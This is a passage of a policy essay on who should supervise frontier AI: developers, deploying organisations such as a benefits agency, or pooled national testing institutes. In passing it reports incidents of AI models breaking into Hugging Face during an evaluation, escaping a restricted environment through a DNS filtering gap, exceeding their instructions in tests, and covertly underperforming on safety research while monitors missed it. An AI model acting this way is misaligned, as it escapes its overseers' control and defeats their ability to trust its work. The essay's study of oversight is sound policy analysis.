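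guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, praises the essay but replies that it risks becoming a case for doing nothing. The reply has more force for supervision than for building models. Leicht thinks a half-funded frontier laboratory is hardly worth having, because a model that lags behind gives little protection against a cut-off. A half-funded testing institute can still find faults that a developer missed.

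### Other critics of self-sufficiency

The Tony Blair Institute's January 2026 report calls the wish to build everything at home understandable but wrong. It describes three goals that no country can fully achieve together: control over critical systems, access to the best capabilities, and consistent policy across government. It advises governments to secure access to frontier models first, then decide which tasks must be carried out domestically. It also advises them to invest in the people and institutions needed to evaluate and govern AI, and to keep fallback options for services such as health care. A country that followed this advice would rely on foreign models but do some of the supervision itself.

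Frazier's criticism is narrower than the Lawfare article's title suggests. It applies to "strong" AI sovereignty, in which a country controls all the data, computing, talent and energy that its AI requires. Frazier fears that this would encourage an arms race, direct money towards military projects and confine research to secretive national laboratories. Frazier finds "weak" sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some of these inputs, more acceptable. But the article was written in April 2025 largely in response to American policy, including limits on chip exports and the Trump administration's "go-it-alone" strategy, so it is awkward evidence for trusting the home government. Frazier would prefer agreements under which countries share technology by default and must justify withholding it.

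Chatham House describes a strategy closer to full reliance, in which a middle power commits to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. It still advises countries to keep the ability to monitor and evaluate foreign systems. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) likewise rejects both self-sufficiency and a break with valuable partners, and calls for enough domestic capacity to preserve a choice.

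### Failures of self-supervision

The main objection to relying on developers is that they supervise their own models imperfectly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though OpenAI had the access and expertise that are supposed to make developers the best supervisors. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (TIME, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work.

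Another escape followed on 20 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment by finding a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. OpenAI's mechanism for stopping it failed, which is a reason for some caution about the company's promise that Control Room will work when other systems fail.

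Moving dangerous tests from a company to a national institute does not by itself make them safe, since public testers have had similar trouble. In the AISI tests, agents exceeded their instructions in nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published in November 2026, bears more directly on the argument from knowledge. It reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. A developer can therefore have extensive access to a model and still misjudge it. An outsider with black-box access would probably have found the problem even harder to detect, so the finding supports giving outside testers deep access more than it supports outside testing in general.

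Developers also have a conflict of interest, because the company that writes the safety standard, runs the test and decides what to publish is the one that loses money from a delay. OpenAI acknowledges that the standards are unfinished. Its September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The paper says OpenAI is still working towards full safety cases, meaning rigorous arguments backed by evidence.

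### Outside assessors as a remedy

Those who favour relying on developers can reply that developers should let independent experts inside and allow them to publish what they find. Both leading American developers began doing this in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access to the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

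OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside organisations. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says the access is not comparable to an employee's. The table draws on the assessors' announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and on terms that Mowshowitz collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

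**The outside assessors at OpenAI**

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the run and access agreed with OpenAI |
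| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce will see raw reasoning text and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff involved. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also ask for intellectual property and other non-public information to be redacted.

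Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The right to describe such limits is valuable because a foreign government that reads a report with missing evidence will at least know that evidence is missing and how much it matters. The right has already proved useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in December Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

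The arrangement gives a foreign government better information than a developer's own account, at almost no cost. A country without an institute could use the reports to decide which models to treat with more caution, and could compare an assessor's findings with what the developer tells its customers.

But the government has no right to ask its own questions. Transluce gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. A developer is most likely to see a new danger first in those models, so the public report will leave out some of the knowledge that makes developers attractive supervisors. A large buyer could demand the full findings as a condition of a national contract, but a small country would probably have to accept the published version.

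The health ministry faces a further problem because the assessors are studying how OpenAI trains and monitors its models. Even an excellent report on deception during training would not show how many urgent letters the model sorts as routine, or whether the clerks could cope if the ministry switched the model off.

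## The case for giving the final say to the organisation that uses the AI

The health ministry can count the urgent letters its model misses without outside assessors. It also knows which clinics are short of doctors and what happens to a patient whose letter goes astray. Some people conclude that the deploying organisation should decide whether an AI system may take a particular action, while the developer limits what the model can do in general.

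AI agents have made the question more pressing because they can send a file, change a setting or stop a payment themselves. When a model only labels letters, a clerk still takes the next step.

### Wang's two models of authority

In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) asks who should have the right to authorise, delay, escalate or refuse a high-impact action by an AI system, and to justify it afterwards. Wang compares two answers. "Frontier-provider sovereignty" gives special authority to the developer of the most capable models because it sees dangerous abilities first. "Action-centered deployer sovereignty" gives authority to the organisation that authorises the action, makes it part of its work and bears the consequences.

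Wang considers ordinary cases in which an agent sends a confidential file to an outside law firm, changes a setting in a live payment system, or gives a contractor temporary access during an emergency. The developer sees only an upload or a command, and doesn't know whether the law firm is an approved recipient, how much business depends on the payment system, or who may grant the contractor an exception. Wang calls the danger of letting the developer decide anyway "authority without consequence".

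The paper scores both models on six criteria.

**Wang's comparison of the two models**

| Criterion | Question | Developer's authority | Deploying organisation's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the legal, commercial and other consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can the decision-maker distinguish actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
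| Runtime portability | Does the arrangement work across software from several suppliers? | Weak | Strong |
| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record that survives later scrutiny? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Does it make use of early knowledge of dangerous abilities? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid giving more power to a few companies? | Weak | Strong |

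The deploying organisation scores better than the developer on five of Wang's six criteria, but that count means little. Wang assigned the scores by judgement and chose the criteria with everyday business actions in mind. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the one criterion that favours the developer would matter more than the other five.

Wang also has an interest in the result. Wang works for Ond Holdings, a Toronto company, and promotes Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a scheme Wang introduced in an earlier paper. A certificate accompanies each action through five checkpoints, which cover whether the action is admissible, its start, the assumptions behind it, its approval and its outcome. The scheme's main selling points are runtime portability and evidentiary closure. Wang acknowledges that being close to the scheme creates a risk of bias.

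However, the underlying idea does not depend on Wang's scheme. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, separately proposes cryptographically signing an agent's actions so that investigators can trace each one back through the chain of delegation to the person responsible.

Wang uses the word "sovereignty" but concludes that control should be shared. Developers should limit what models can do and decide whether a dangerous model goes on sale at all, while deploying organisations should decide whether a given action goes ahead. Where an action raises risks in both areas, the developer and the organisation should both have to agree. Wang thinks the argument is strongest for organisations that use several suppliers and must satisfy auditors, and weaker where one supplier runs nearly everything and the actions are low-risk.

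Wang cites an IBM survey as evidence of demand for such an arrangement. Two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers surveyed were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. This is a mismatch between responsibility and control, but governments could also correct it by making developers pay for more of the harm. The EU has moved some way in that direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers (*The Conscience Fallacy*, 2026).

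### Whether Wang describes Amodei fairly

Wang presents Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the clearest public advocate of developer authority. As Wang correctly reports, Amodei wants outsiders to test and audit frontier models, and wants unsafe releases blocked or reversed. But in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes giving the government the power to block them. A government agency or an authorised private body would test models above a computing-power threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release only on those grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism. Axios interpreted the essay the same way in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

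Amodei also writes that it is unsafe to entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies, and that both need checks on their power. That is hard to reconcile with "frontier-provider sovereignty". The essay does not discuss who should approve a customer's payments or file transfers, so it does not support the view Wang argues against.

Wang has better evidence in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. By Wang's account, the main decisions under that policy rest on the company's own thresholds, risk reports and executives, so the label fits Anthropic's internal rules better than the laws Amodei proposes. Wang leaves release decisions to the "provider / upstream authority", so Amodei may trust developers less than Wang does on that question.

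### What the rules ask of deploying organisations

The EU's AI Act calls the supplier of an AI system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Most of the deployer's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for deciding on public benefits.

Article 14 deals mainly with design. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets human overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. The provider builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

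Article 26 tells the deployer what to do with such a system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page includes these duties:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need;
- suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority;
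- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them;
- tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that changed the dates, cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

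The American rules are looser. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and covers AI from design to use. Wang explains that it divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), which each organisation can adapt to its needs, resources and tolerance for risk. A hospital that adopts the framework gets a method for managing AI but no new rights against its supplier.

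NIST is revising the framework, and some responsibilities remain unsettled. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people about incidents involving "super intelligence". The matters it lists for further work include how to collect evidence and how to divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

In 2026, Singapore published a governance framework specifically for AI agents. According to Wang, this practical guide for businesses says humans must remain accountable and keep meaningful control throughout an agent's life. It also says organisations should allocate responsibilities clearly, internally and with outside parties, and combine technical controls with good procedures and responsible users.

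Wang reads the American and Singaporean frameworks as strongly favouring deployers, and the EU's law as mixed but leaning towards providers. This reading is plausible as an account of who has duties but weaker as evidence of who has authority, because a government can hold a hospital responsible for an AI system without giving the hospital any control over the supplier. The EU's law comes closest to giving deployers real power, since it requires systems that overseers can override and sets out when deployers should suspend them.

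### An example: suspending a benefit payment

Suppose that in 2028 a benefits agency in an EU country uses an AI agent, running on a foreign developer's model, to compare claims with payroll records. The agent finds wages that a claimant has not declared and proposes to suspend her housing benefit of €600 a month. This is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page treats as high-risk even systems that only flag suspicious applications for a human to investigate, because a flag can lead to delay or suspension.

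The agency lets the agent write a proposal but gives it no access to the payment system. The benefit continues while the proposal waits in a queue, because the claimant may need the money for rent and the agency can try to recover an overpayment later. A caseworker opens the payroll record and finds that the wages were holiday pay from a job that ended before the claim began. The caseworker refuses the proposal, and the developer has no say in the decision.

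If the caseworker had approved it, the claimant could have asked the agency to explain. The European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out her right to learn the main elements of the decision and the role the AI system played in it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must enable people to challenge the decision. She could dispute a specific claim, such as that she earned €900 in March, much more easily than a statement that "the system identified a discrepancy".

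**Illustration: control over a proposed suspension**

| Step | Who acts | Records needed | If the supplier changes the model | If the supplier keeps the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent | The proposal, the data behind it and the model version | The number or type of proposals may change without warning | The agency sees the proposal but not the steps that led to it |
| Hold | The payment system, or any caseworker | Time of the hold and reason | Still works | Still works |
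| Approve | A trained caseworker, with a supervisor for severe cases | Payroll record, rule applied, name and time | Works, but earlier tests no longer show how far to trust the agent | Works if the agency has the payroll record |
| Refuse | The caseworker | Reason for refusal | Still works | Still works |
| Stop the agent | A senior manager | Weekly counts of proposals and refusals | The agency may notice a problem late | The agency has less evidence of what went wrong |
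| Explain | The agency | All of the above | The agency may be unable to rerun the old version | The agency can give the caseworker's reasons but perhaps not the agent's role |

A change of model can also make approval less effective, even if the approval step remains. If the caseworkers have ten hours a week to review 40 proposals from the agent, they can spend 15 minutes on each. If an update raises the number to 120, they have five minutes per proposal and may begin to approve proposals without opening the records. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and that routine approval offers limited protection. The agency could cap the number of weekly proposals and hold all proposals after an unexpected update.

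The AI Act only partly solves the problem of the logs. The deployer must keep only the logs it controls, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an unofficial copy of the rules, shows that the provider's duty is limited in the same way. An agency without the logs has to ask the supplier for them, possibly after the contract has ended. It would do better to save its own record of every proposal from the first day and to have the contract require notice of updates and copies of the logs. Wang's certificates address this problem well, though they cannot include information that the supplier never disclosed.

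The agency could also build its own agent on top of a developer's model. This would give the agency more control over the design and the logs, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a deployer can also count as a provider under the Act. The agency might then have to meet the provider's duties as well, including the design duties in Article 14.

The example also shows a weakness in Wang's first criterion. After a wrongful suspension, the agency may have to apologise and repay the missed benefits, but the claimant may lose her home. The AI Act's preamble (*Recital 58*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) describes people who receive such benefits as typically dependent on them and vulnerable in relation to the authorities. If authority should go to whoever bears the consequences, the claimant has a better claim to it than the agency, which may also be under pressure to save money. Her right to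 an explanation helps only after the decision. The agency's "final" say is therefore acceptable only if a tribunal or another outside body can overturn it.

### Faults that the organisation cannot see

Caseworkers can refuse an agent's proposal only if it reaches them. The agent might act without making one, because a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. AISI's agents, for example, went beyond their instructions. A written instruction not to suspend payments may fail, so the agency should set up the payment system to block the agent from suspending them.

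Caseworkers also never see the claims that the agent passes over. If undeclared wages are equally common in two regions but the agent looks for them properly in only one, the caseworkers will enforce the rules only in that region, even if every suspension they approve is correct.

The agency can find this fault by checking a random sample of the claims the agent did not flag. To detect some kinds of discrimination, it would also need sensitive data, such as claimants' ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus makes this easier by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

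Sampling is much less likely to reveal a rare hidden trigger, or a model that covertly does worse work on certain tasks. OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed such behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, and a benefits agency has far less information. Wang accepts that organisations cannot always detect hidden faults, but says developers should disclose more test results and send better warnings. The organisation would keep its authority over each action, but its decisions would depend on what the developer chose to report.

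Wang's own evidence makes this reply less reassuring. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Wang cites the fall as a reason not to give developers more authority, but it is also a reason to doubt that they will volunteer the warnings. Whether or not the organisation has the final say over what the model does, it needs somebody with deeper access to test the model.

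### Small organisations

Even large organisations struggle to supervise agents. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) said deployers can find it hard to keep human oversight of every agent and decision. They feared that agents would keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear owner to shut them down. A town housing office with twelve employees would probably find this even harder.

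EU lawmakers have already relaxed one duty partly for this reason. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Under the Digital Omnibus, which cites the burden on smaller firms in particular, they now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The change saves small organisations some work, but it doesn't help a caseworker who doesn't understand the agent to oversee it.

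Wang suggests that developers provide a minimum set of safeguards for everyone and that local organisations decide on anything beyond that. This would help, but the organisations least able to check a developer's work would still rely on it most.

Sector regulators could reduce that reliance because they already know the work and the organisations. Under Article 26, for example, a bank can meet its duty to monitor AI systems by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. A benefits inspectorate could similarly list the actions that always need human approval and write standard contract terms on logs and updates.

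Some public bodies already offer guidance. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has a guide to human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, directs readers to the European Commission's help desk for the Act. Sharing guidance costs little, but it does not provide people to review the cases.

A shared service could supply the specialists. If twelve small agencies can each spare half a post, they can employ six full-time people to test every update on old cases, store the logs and watch for unusual changes. Each agency's caseworkers would still decide individual claims. The shared team would also find patterns that a single agency would miss. At an agency that handles 2,000 claims a year, a fault that affects one claim in 2,000 might appear once a year and look like an isolated mistake. Across twelve agencies of that size, it would appear about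 twelve times.

The shared team would still have only black-box access to a hosted model unless the developer agreed to more. Twelve agencies negotiating together are more likely to get that agreement than one alone, but they are still a small customer for a frontier developer.

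## The case for sharing supervision among countries

Countries could pool their testers for much the same reasons that the twelve benefits agencies could. Supporters of shared supervision want several middle powers to pay jointly for testers and tools, and to negotiate with developers as one large customer.

If ten countries split the cost of an institute the size of AISI equally, each would pay £6.6 million a year instead of £66 million and supply about ten technical staff instead of a hundred. Meetings, translation and travel would add to the cost, but even if they doubled it, each country would pay a fifth of what its own institute would cost.

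A pool would mainly run tests whose results hold in every country. The health ministry would still have to check the model on its own patients' letters, although it could use the pool's software and ask the pool's staff for advice.

### The proposals from IPPR and Chatham House

IPPR's November 2026 report describes two camps in Britain. One would accept dependence on American AI and negotiate the best available terms. The other would spread Britain's reliance across more countries and build British technology that others need. IPPR doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint on its own, even after ambitious reforms. It recommends that Britain manage its dependence on American frontier models together with other middle powers that bring "substantive pooled capability" and could become indispensable as a group.

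That condition is a problem for the countries that most need a pool. A country with few engineers and no spare computing power has little to contribute, and its partners may want it mainly for its data and languages.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats sharing as one of four strategies, alongside specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with a superpower, and hedging by using several suppliers. Chatham House recommends sharing to countries that refuse to align and are too weak to specialise. These countries would invest jointly in computing, harmonise their rules and buying standards, and bargain as a group with AI companies and superpowers. The main attraction is that a superpower would find it harder to isolate or coerce a single member.

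The EU is the most developed example of this sharing. Its members share supercomputers, research programmes and the AI Act, which no single state could have matched. But Chatham House does not expect the EU to become a leader in frontier AI, and notes that its members still depend overwhelmingly on American cloud companies. Sharing gives a country more influence but does not make it autonomous. Chatham House bases these judgements on policy documents, workshops and informal interviews, not on a comparison of how earlier sharing arrangements performed.

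In July, shortly before Britain changed prime minister, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised the incoming government to "pool what you can". It gave the example of gov.uk, the British government's website, whose code many friendly countries have copied and adapted. It also said that AISI gave Britain an international standing that money could not buy. By October other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) again urged Britain to help them do so.

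Both think tanks write mainly about the supply of AI, but in some ways their argument suits supervision better. Testing software costs almost nothing to copy, as gov.uk's code did, and a pool of testers costs much less than a pool of model builders. Leicht's estimate for a coalition with its own frontier AI works out at $125 billion a year, more than a thousand times AISI's annual funding.

In another way, the argument suits supervision less well, because a coalition that trained its own model could examine it freely, while a coalition of testers would still need developers to give it access to theirs. To press for access, the coalition could refuse to buy any model its institute had not examined. A developer might ignore that threat from one health ministry but would take it more seriously from the public services of ten countries, provided all ten were prepared to carry it out.

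### Existing cooperation

The main forum for shared testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, they confirmed the new name in December 2025, when the UK also became the network's coordinator.

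The network includes the United States, so it is not a coalition of middle powers. American membership brings expertise and contacts with developers, but it also makes members unlikely to use the network to bargain collectively with American companies.

So far the network has mostly worked on methods. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the advice. Evaluators should define what they want to find out, choose suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, work systematically to draw out a model's abilities, and keep proper logs. Institutes need this sort of agreement to pool their results, because one institute can't rely on another's result without knowing how the other obtained it.

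In a paper, one member, France's INESIA, advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision a test will inform, and to run quick tests before deeper ones. Another member, Canada's institute, argues in its own paper for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive details, such as biological or cyber test data and working methods for bypassing a model's safeguards. This is sensible, but another institute would need those details to repeat the most serious tests, so members of a pool would have to trust each other with them.

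Britain also has agreements with individual countries. Computer Weekly's *Liz Kendall talks up work with ‘middle power nations’ on sovereign tech* reports on a speech in which Kendall, then technology secretary, listed the Entente Cordiale with France, a Growth and Innovation Partnership with Canada, a Digital Partnership with Japan and a science partnership with Germany. Most are broad technology agreements. The article mentions joint work on AI security only for Canada, and its example for Germany is a £6 million quantum project.

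Other arrangements come closer to supervision. AISI, under its old name, began a research partnership with Inria, France's national institute for digital science (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration*). In April, Kendall said that many countries wanted to learn from AISI, which had just shown that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

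The agreement with Australia, which the UK government (2026) announced in May, is more specific about testing. The Australian Government says the two institutes aim to share information on new abilities and risks, exchange good testing practice and do joint research. Britain and the United States have also jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would add political commitments on human control of AI.

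Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI-like bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help, so much of the present cooperation is Britain passing on what it has learned. This is useful to the receiving countries, but it does not give them a common budget or a right to test the models that AISI receives. A developer that lends AISI an unreleased model does not automatically agree to let other countries' institutes use it.

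### Who controls a shared test

Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority over a joint test. Design authority is the power to decide what the test covers, how to score it and how to interpret the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access the test depends on.

Suppose the health ministry's country joins a shared test of medical AI. Its nurses write sample letters, but a foreign institute decides what counts as a dangerous mistake and runs the model on its own computers. The nurses have what Adan and colleagues call content authority, a limited form of design authority in which they contribute material within rules that somebody else has set. If the developer updates the model, the country can't repeat the test unless the foreign institute agrees.

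Combining the two kinds of authority gives four arrangements.

**Four arrangements for an evaluator**

| Arrangement | Does the evaluator design the test? | Does it control the infrastructure? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | No, or only in part | No | Kenya's institute in the network's joint tests |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages |
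| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes, or in part | Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation testing speech recognition |
| Execution without design | No | Yes | The EU AI Office in the 2025 test of AI agents |

"Extractive" is a harsh word for Kenya's part, since Kenyan staff did substantial work and are named as co-authors. Adan and colleagues record such credit separately, because being credited on a report doesn't enable a country to run the next test.

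### The African projects

Adan and colleagues first looked for African AI evaluations from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled their differences by discussion.

Only two of the twelve reached a high level of independence, and neither was expensive. Sunbird AI used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end chips. SAfriSenti, a South African university project on the sentiment of tweets in five languages, used the universities' computers and paid cloud services, and volunteers labelled the data. Both teams designed their own work and controlled what they needed to carry it out. But neither was testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, which would have cost far more and required a developer's cooperation.

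Other teams designed their own tests but depended on companies for access to the models. Uhura, a benchmark of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their commercial services. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several co-authors. The team published independently but had only black-box access, which either company could end. IrokoBench, a similar project covering 17 languages, had to combine five short-term sources of support.

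In a Spanish-led study of an AI system that reads fetal ultrasound scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied images from 120 patients, while researchers in Spain did the design and analysis. The whole study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so hardware was not the obstacle to sharing the work more evenly. A pool that bought computers for its poorer members and changed nothing else could end up with the same division of work.

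Across the projects, design authority alone never raised independence above a partial level. This is partly because of how Adan and colleagues define independence. Their definition includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so a team without infrastructure could hardly have scored high. They acknowledge this and, with only twelve cases, describe the link as a documented pattern rather than a statistical result.

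### The network's joint tests

The African projects might reflect poverty more than how countries share work. To check this, Adan and colleagues also coded each network member's role in three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cyber security in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. That gave 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the last exercise. The pilot's report names only the three leading institutes, so the role is known for 22 of the records.

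**Documented roles in the three joint exercises**

| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cyber security, February 2025 | AI agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Language work or analysis only | Did not take part |
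| Japan | Role unknown | Led and ran models | Language work or analysis only |
| Australia | Role unknown | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
| France | Role unknown | Designed new parts, no known model runs | Designed new parts and ran models |
| South Korea | Role unknown | Language work or analysis only | Designed new parts and ran models |
| EU AI Office | Role unknown | Language work or analysis only | Ran models |
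| Canada | Role unknown | Language work or analysis only | Language work or analysis only |
| Kenya | Role unknown | Language work or analysis only | Designed new parts, no known model runs |

Institutes ran models in all eight of their leading roles, but in only five of their other 14 known roles. Australia held two of those five, running independent tests in Mandarin in the second exercise and cyber tests in the third, so an institute can run its own tests without leading an exercise.

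Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented model run. Canada is a rich country, and its work on Cantonese and Farsi resembled Kenya's on Kiswahili, so national income cannot fully explain this. Canada may have agreed to specialise in languages, and the published reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's.

In the second exercise, Kenya reviewed the models' Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks, but Singapore ran them on its own testing platform and supplied the scoring rules. Four institutes outside the leadership helped design the third exercise, and Kenya's was the only one that did not run models.

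The second exercise shows what the participants gained from sharing. Singapore ran more than 6,000 translated prompts through two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes gave a disclaimer followed by part of a harmful set of instructions. These findings would help a Kenyan ministry choose between the two models, and Kenya got them without paying for the model runs.

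But both models were open-weight, so the institutes could run them without the developers' consent. The exercise is therefore poor evidence about whether a coalition could persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to give all its members access to a closed model.

The joint tests also revealed a problem with automated scoring, in which one AI model marks another's answers. In the third exercise, automated scores differed from human reviewers' scores on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the scoring model. Scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, has no institute in the network, and Kenya did not control the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice the errors had the least control over the scoring tools.

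The second exercise complicates this explanation. Its scorer disagreed with humans most often in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15%), even though Japan had co-led the exercise and run its own tests. So a leading role does not guarantee good scoring in a country's language, and Adan and colleagues do not claim to have shown that unequal authority caused the errors. Every language would have needed human checks, whoever was in charge.

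### What a pooled institute would need

Adan and colleagues want joint testing to continue under new conditions, which anyone could check against the published record of an exercise. They judge that Kenya's role in the test of AI agents did not fully meet any of them. If ten small countries, including the health ministry's, set up the £66 million institute described earlier, it would have to settle four matters to meet the conditions.

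First, each participant should receive model access and computing power directly, not only through the leader's platform. The ten countries could share one set of machines, as long as staff in each could log in and start their own tests. They would also need contracts with developers, not just free credits. Those contracts would have to name all ten members, cover several years and include access to a model's internal workings when a test required it.

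Each member should also lead at least one part of the work, including its measures and scoring. The health ministry's country might lead on medical letters while another led on fraud. A country that supplied ten specialists could manage one subject, though probably not five. Members would check automated scores against human judgement in their own languages before anyone relied on them.

Publication rights matter because members may disagree about a result. Adan and colleagues want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped build. The institute would need an exception for dangerous material, similar to the one Canada's institute suggests. For a biological test, it could publish the purpose, method and overall result but let only vetted staff see the questions. The exception would have to be narrow, or a member could use it to suppress an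 embarrassing finding.

Lasting funding may be the hardest condition to meet. All twelve African projects relied on grants, credits or other temporary support, which is enough for a single study but not for following a model through years of updates. Kenya's institute already has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power. If two members left the ten-country institute, the other eight would each have to pay £8.25 million instead of £6.6 million to keep it the same size. Five-year commitments with a long notice period for leaving would give the remaining members time to adjust.

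These conditions would reduce the savings from pooling. Singapore ran ten languages efficiently on one platform, and ten teams repeating the work would have added cost and perhaps errors. The countries could keep most of the efficiency by running routine tests centrally and giving each member the right to rerun any test itself. Members would seldom use that right, but it would protect a country that doubted a result or wanted to test an update before the others did.

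### Diverging interests

The most serious objection to shared supervision is that allies may want different things. In February 2026, NIST, which houses the American institute CAISI, said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for high scientific standards (NIST, 2026). Other governments surely promote their own interests too, but most of the companies whose models the network might want to examine are based in the United States.

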